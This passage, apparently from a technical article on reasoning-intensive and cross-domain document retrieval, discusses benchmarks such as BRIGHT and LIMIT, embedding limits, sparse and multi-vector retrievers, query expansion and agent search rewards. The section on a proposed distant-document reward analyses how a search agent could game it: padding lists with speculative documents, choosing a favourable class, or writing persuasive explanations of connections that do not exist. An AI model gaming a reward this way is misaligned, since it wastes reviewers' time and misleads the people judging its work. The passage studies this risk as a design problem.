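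The table gives the average nDCG@10 for several systems. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists the scores of ReasonIR-8B and DIVER-Retriever, two dense models trained for this kind of search. *RICE-PO* (2026) gives the score for Diver, a system that also uses a language model's reasoning. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) reports the highest score on the leaderboard at the end of August 2025, though other systems may have scored higher since.

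| System | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.145 |
| BM25, with GPT-4 reordering the first 100 results | 0.170 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 0.244 |
| BM25, with GPT-4's reasoning as the query | 0.270 |
| DIVER-Retriever | 0.289 |
| Diver | 0.372 |
| Highest on the leaderboard, 31 August 2025 | about 0.46 |

GPT-4, now an old model, improved BM25's results much more when it reasoned about the question before the search than when it reordered the results afterward. Reordering cannot add documents that BM25 missed.

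BRIGHT is a good test of whether a system can find documents whose relevance must be inferred, but a weaker test of search across fields. Most of its subjects have their own collection, so a biology question is compared only with documents gathered for biology questions. Testers could merge the collections and report recall by subject, but they would have to check whether documents from other subjects were relevant to each question.

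### The retriever: LIMIT

Weller and colleagues built LIMIT to test whether a single vector per document can represent enough combinations of documents. If three documents are points on a line, with B between A and C, no query on that line can have A and C as its two nearest documents, because B is always nearer than one of them. Moving the points into a plane solves the problem for three documents, but larger collections have many more combinations.

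The researchers proved a lower limit on the number of dimensions. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query must give each document in the set a higher score than any document outside it, by at least 2γ. If all the vectors have length 1, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The reason is that queries for different sets must be some distance apart, and only a limited number of such queries fit in a space of d dimensions. With γ = 0.1, a million documents and sets of 100, a retriever needs at least 425 dimensions. For sets of 1,000 it needs at least 3,296, close to the 4,096 of the largest models in common use.

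LIMIT has 50,000 documents and 1,000 queries, each with two correct documents. All the correct documents come from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair. The queries are easy to answer by reading the documents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 correctly when given the 46 at once. But the dense models struggled to reach 20 percent recall@100 on the full collection.

The theorem doesn't explain this failure. For pairs among 46 documents, the formula requires only three dimensions, and Weller and colleagues found by direct calculation that 12 were enough. The models they tested had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions.

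Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced the difficulty to how the encoder places new queries. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to calculate the best query vector they could find for each query. On LIMIT, these query vectors retrieved every correct document, even with a small 2019 model, so the document vectors could support the right answers. The researchers then trained Qwen3-Embedding-4B on 700 of the queries and tested it on the other 300. It found all the correct documents for the training queries but only 6.8 percent for the new ones, although every document in the group of 46 had appeared in training.

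Results on BRIGHT were similar. The calculated vectors retrieved over 95 percent of the relevant documents for most subjects. After training, Qwen3-Embedding-4B retrieved 98.2 percent of the relevant documents for the training questions but 24.5 percent for new ones. The calculated vectors show only that a suitable position exists, because they were calculated using the answers, which a real encoder doesn't have. Some subjects had fewer than 80 training questions, so a larger training set might narrow the gap.

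Theoretical results are mixed on whether a single vector per text is enough for retrieval. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) shows that the number of dimensions the best possible vectors need grows only logarithmically with the collection's size. But in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed sets of queries and documents for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large, while several smaller vectors per text would be enough. On a test based on these sets, training improved single-vector models only slightly.

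### Other ways to represent a text

A multi-vector model stores a vector for each word or part of a word. To score a document, it finds the document vector most similar to each query vector and adds up the similarities. A learned sparse model gives a text a weight for each entry in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and word parts. Most weights are zero, but the model can give nonzero weights to related words that the text does not contain.

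In November 2026, Formal, Erbacher and colleagues compared the three kinds in *SPARSEUP*, using models with fewer than 150 million parameters. They also tested the models on BRIGHT-Pro, a revision of BRIGHT introduced in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026).

| Model | Kind | LIMIT, recall@2 | LIMIT, recall@100 | BRIGHT-Pro, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseOn | Dense | 0.8% | 6.8% | 0.296 |
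| SPARSEUP | Learned sparse | 8.1% | 34.7% | 0.345 |
| SPARSEUP-v2 | Learned sparse, more training | 28.2% | 74.1% | 0.494 |
| LateOn | Multi-vector | 74.2% | 96.2% | 0.361 |

LateOn was by far the best on LIMIT, but SPARSEUP-v2 was much better on BRIGHT-Pro. LIMIT's queries name the same item that appears in the document, which favors models that compare individual words. Comparing words helps less when the connection has to be inferred. Training mattered at least as much as the kind of model. The simpler SPARSEUP scored slightly below LateOn on BRIGHT-Pro, and additional training raised its score by 0.149.

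A developer who wants high cross-domain recall should therefore not choose a retriever by its LIMIT score alone. Running several kinds of retriever and combining their results is a reasonable precaution, though fusing BM25 with a dense model barely narrowed the gap between patent classes.

Developers could also train a retriever on more citations that cross classes, then test it on pairs of fields that were absent from training. The test pairs must be new because, as Wikum and colleagues' results show, an encoder can learn its training queries almost perfectly without learning to handle others.

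*With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that dense retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that simple programs can predict them. An agent warned of these blind spots could switch to a lexical search for the affected names, though this too would need testing.

### Predicting the words of a collection

A better query can make up for some of a retriever's weaknesses. For example, SIRA, the system in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, adds predicted terms to queries and documents.

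For the engineer's query "drone propeller icing", the model might propose "rime accretion", "supercooled droplets", "cryo-aerodynamic fouling" and "ice". Suppose the index shows that these occur in 14, 60, 0 and 9,000 of the library's 50,000 documents. SIRA would drop the third term because it occurs nowhere, and might drop the fourth because it is too common. It then scores each document as

score = BM25(original query) + w × BM25(added terms)

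where w sets the weight of the added terms. The turbine report still scores zero for the original query, but it can now rank high because of "rime accretion".

Researchers at Meta and Rice University tested SIRA on ten standard collections. Its average recall@10 was 69.1 percent, compared with 53.0 percent for BM25 alone and 64.8 percent for E5, a dense retriever. HyDE, in which the same language model writes an imaginary answer document and adds it to the query, averaged 48.0 percent. This suggests that adding plausible text is not enough and that checking terms against the collection helps. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking, because SIRA also adds terms to the documents.

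The researchers also tested SIRA on 232 difficult questions whose answers are in a collection of 25.6 million Wikipedia pages. Here SIRA used Wikipedia's own categories instead of adding terms to the pages. It could run several searches, but it could not use the results of one to write the next. The table compares SIRA with agents that used the Perplexity search engine and could read results as they searched.

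| Language model | Search system | Recall@10 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SIRA | 15.3% | 36.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Perplexity | 4.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | SIRA | 13.1% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Perplexity | 6.9% | 31.5% |

SIRA was better at putting the right page near the top, but with GPT-5.4, the agent that could read its own search results found many more of the right pages within the first 100. Predicting the vocabulary in advance therefore does not always replace learning it from the documents.

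Some of SIRA's success may also come from what its language model memorized in training. In a published example, the question describes a video game by its release date and the birth months of its makers. The model's first search already contains the game's name, LocoRoco, so the search in effect confirmed a guess. Guessing works well for famous subjects, but the researchers have not tested SIRA on collections far from the model's training data. They could do so with a company's private archive, full of names like the "Roman circle method" in the BART lawsuit. Removing or changing the Wikipedia categories would also show how much SIRA depends on correct labels.

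### Adapting queries to the retriever

The best wording also depends on the retriever. In *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to rewrite questions for particular retrievers. Each model tried several versions of each question, and training made it more likely to write versions that led the retriever to rank the correct passage higher, as measured by nDCG@10.

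The model learned to write short lists of keywords for BM25. For Contriever, a dense retriever trained on pairs of passages from the same Wikipedia article, the model did well by writing text like an encyclopedia entry. Qwen3 Embedding worked better with questions. Average nDCG@10 rose from 0.450 to as much as 0.569 for BM25 and from 0.615 to 0.641 for Qwen3 Embedding, which had less room to improve.

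A small change in a query's form can greatly affect its score. With Contriever, "Can someone be both white and Latino?" scored 0.542, while "Being white and Latino" scored 0.965. The largest trained model, with 14 billion parameters, learned to write queries in the second form without being instructed to.

Yuan and colleagues found that successful queries for different retrievers had similar meanings but very different wording. They conclude that a query style learned for one retriever does not transfer reliably to another. An agent that uses several retrievers should therefore write a separate query for each. If it sends the same query to all of them, a good retriever could appear to have nothing relevant.

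The researchers also trained models to search twice. A first query may be useful mainly because it reveals words for the second, so they ran four different second queries after each first one and averaged their scores. This gave a steadier estimate of the first query's value than a single second query did. The same method could reward an agent for a first search that turns up another field's vocabulary but no relevant document, but this is untested because the experiments did not measure recall across fields.

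### When an agent stops searching

*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between learning when to search, how to word a query and how to use the results. Learning when to search includes learning when to stop, and the reward strongly influences when an agent stops.

Search-R1, a widely used method from 2025, rewards only the final answer. In the version used by PaperSearchQA, the agent receives 1 if its answer matches the correct one or a listed synonym, and 0 otherwise. In one example, the agent must name the gene mutated in childhood retinoblastoma, an eye cancer, and the correct answer is RB1.

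Suppose 20 abstracts in the collection are relevant. An agent that answers "RB1" gets a reward of 1 whether it found all 20, read only one, or found none and remembered the answer. An agent that finds 19 but names the wrong gene gets 0. This reward therefore doesn't encourage an agent to keep searching after it finds the first useful abstract.

The training results fit this explanation. As training went on, the agents' behaviour became less varied, and they increasingly picked out keywords, searched, and answered as soon as they saw the results. The researchers suspect that the narrow range of questions caused this, since the simple strategy worked for most of them.

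The tests of SIRA measured recall directly. Across ten collections, an agent trained with Search-R1 and using E5 had an average recall@10 of 61.6 percent, compared with 64.8 percent for E5 without an agent. Training the agent to answer questions did not make it better at collecting relevant documents. Many of the collections involve tasks the agent was not trained on, so the comparison is somewhat harsh on it.

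Rewarding an agent for its final answer can encourage complete search if the answer depends on finding all the relevant studies, as the average in a meta-analysis does. But the agent could still get the right average by luck, or because the results of the studies it missed cancel out.

Deciding when to stop searching is hard, partly because later searches usually add less. In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, one older retriever's score on a version of nDCG that rewards covering different aspects of a question rose from 0.296 after one round of searching to 0.359 after two and 0.387 after three. The scores are not strictly comparable because the measure covered five more passages with each round, but the gains seem to shrink.

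An agent that stops when its searches return nothing new may have exhausted only one vocabulary. One proposed remedy is to count the searches that find nothing new separately for each field. The engineer's agent could stop searching aeronautics after three such searches, but it would still have to try wind power and power lines before stopping altogether.

### A reward for distant documents

Developers could also reward cross-domain recall directly. A simple version, with numbers chosen only for illustration, is

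reward = (n + w × d) / (N + w × D) − c × f

where n and d are the near and distant relevant documents that the agent submits, N and D are all the labelled ones, and f is the number of submitted documents without a relevance label. The weight w makes distant documents count for more, and c is the cost of each false one.

Suppose a question has eight near and two distant relevant documents, with w = 4 and c = 0.01. The denominator is 8 + 4 × 2 = 16. An agent that submits six near documents and two false ones gets a reward of 6/16 − 0.02 = 0.355. Another agent submits four near documents, one distant one and five false ones, and gets 8/16 − 0.05 = 0.45. The second agent has lower overall recall (50 percent instead of 60) but a higher reward, because it found a document in another field, which counts four times as much as a near one.

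An agent could exploit this reward in several ways. A distant relevant document adds 4/16, or 0.25, and a false one subtracts only 0.01, so the agent raises its expected reward by submitting any distant document with more than about a 4 percent chance of being relevant. If one guess in 20 is right, 20 guesses add 0.25 and subtract 0.19. The agent would learn to pad its list with documents from other fields, which someone would then have to read.

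Raising the penalty to 0.05 makes such guesses worthwhile only when the chance of relevance is above about 17 percent. But it also discourages the agent from submitting a near document unless that chance is above 44 percent, so recall within the field could fall. The developer would have to try several values and compare recall and precision at each distance, because AutoBool's experiments with different rewards showed that intuition is a poor guide here.

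If the agent can choose the question's class, it can pick one that makes ordinary documents look distant, so the developer should fix the class beforehand. The agent might also collect documents that an indexer has misclassified, because these count as distant even though they use familiar words. Measuring distance by both class and vocabulary would reduce that advantage.

Missing labels are a more serious problem. They are probably most common for documents in other fields, so the reward could penalize the discoveries it is meant to encourage. Experts could judge a sample of the unlabelled documents, and a language model could judge more of them, but the agent might then learn to write convincing explanations of connections that do not exist. The judge should therefore see the documents without the agent's explanations.

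### Reporting an unsuccessful search

Even a well-trained agent will sometimes find nothing. If it reports only "No relevant documents found", the reader can't tell whether it searched widely or gave up after one query. A useful report would list the terms, fields and collections the agent tried, how many documents each search returned, and how many of them the agent opened. It should also include which collections the agent could not access and why it stopped searching.

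This is also a proposal, but most of the information is already in an agent's search record. The agent can check the index, as SIRA does, to distinguish a term that occurs nowhere from one that occurs only in irrelevant documents. It could also report whether its searches found any of the relevant documents the user already knew, which would serve like the seeds in a systematic review.

For the engineer's question about ice on propellers, a report might contain this table.

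| Collection | Field | Terms tried | Documents returned | Opened | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical library | Aeronautics | "propeller icing", "drone icing" | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Technical library | Wind power | "blade icing" | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Patent database | Aircraft de-icing | "rotor" AND "de-icing" | 310 | 50 | 0 |
| Mathematics preprints | Not searched | None | – | – | – |

A colleague who works on wind turbines could see from it that the agent looked in the right field but never tried the word "rime".
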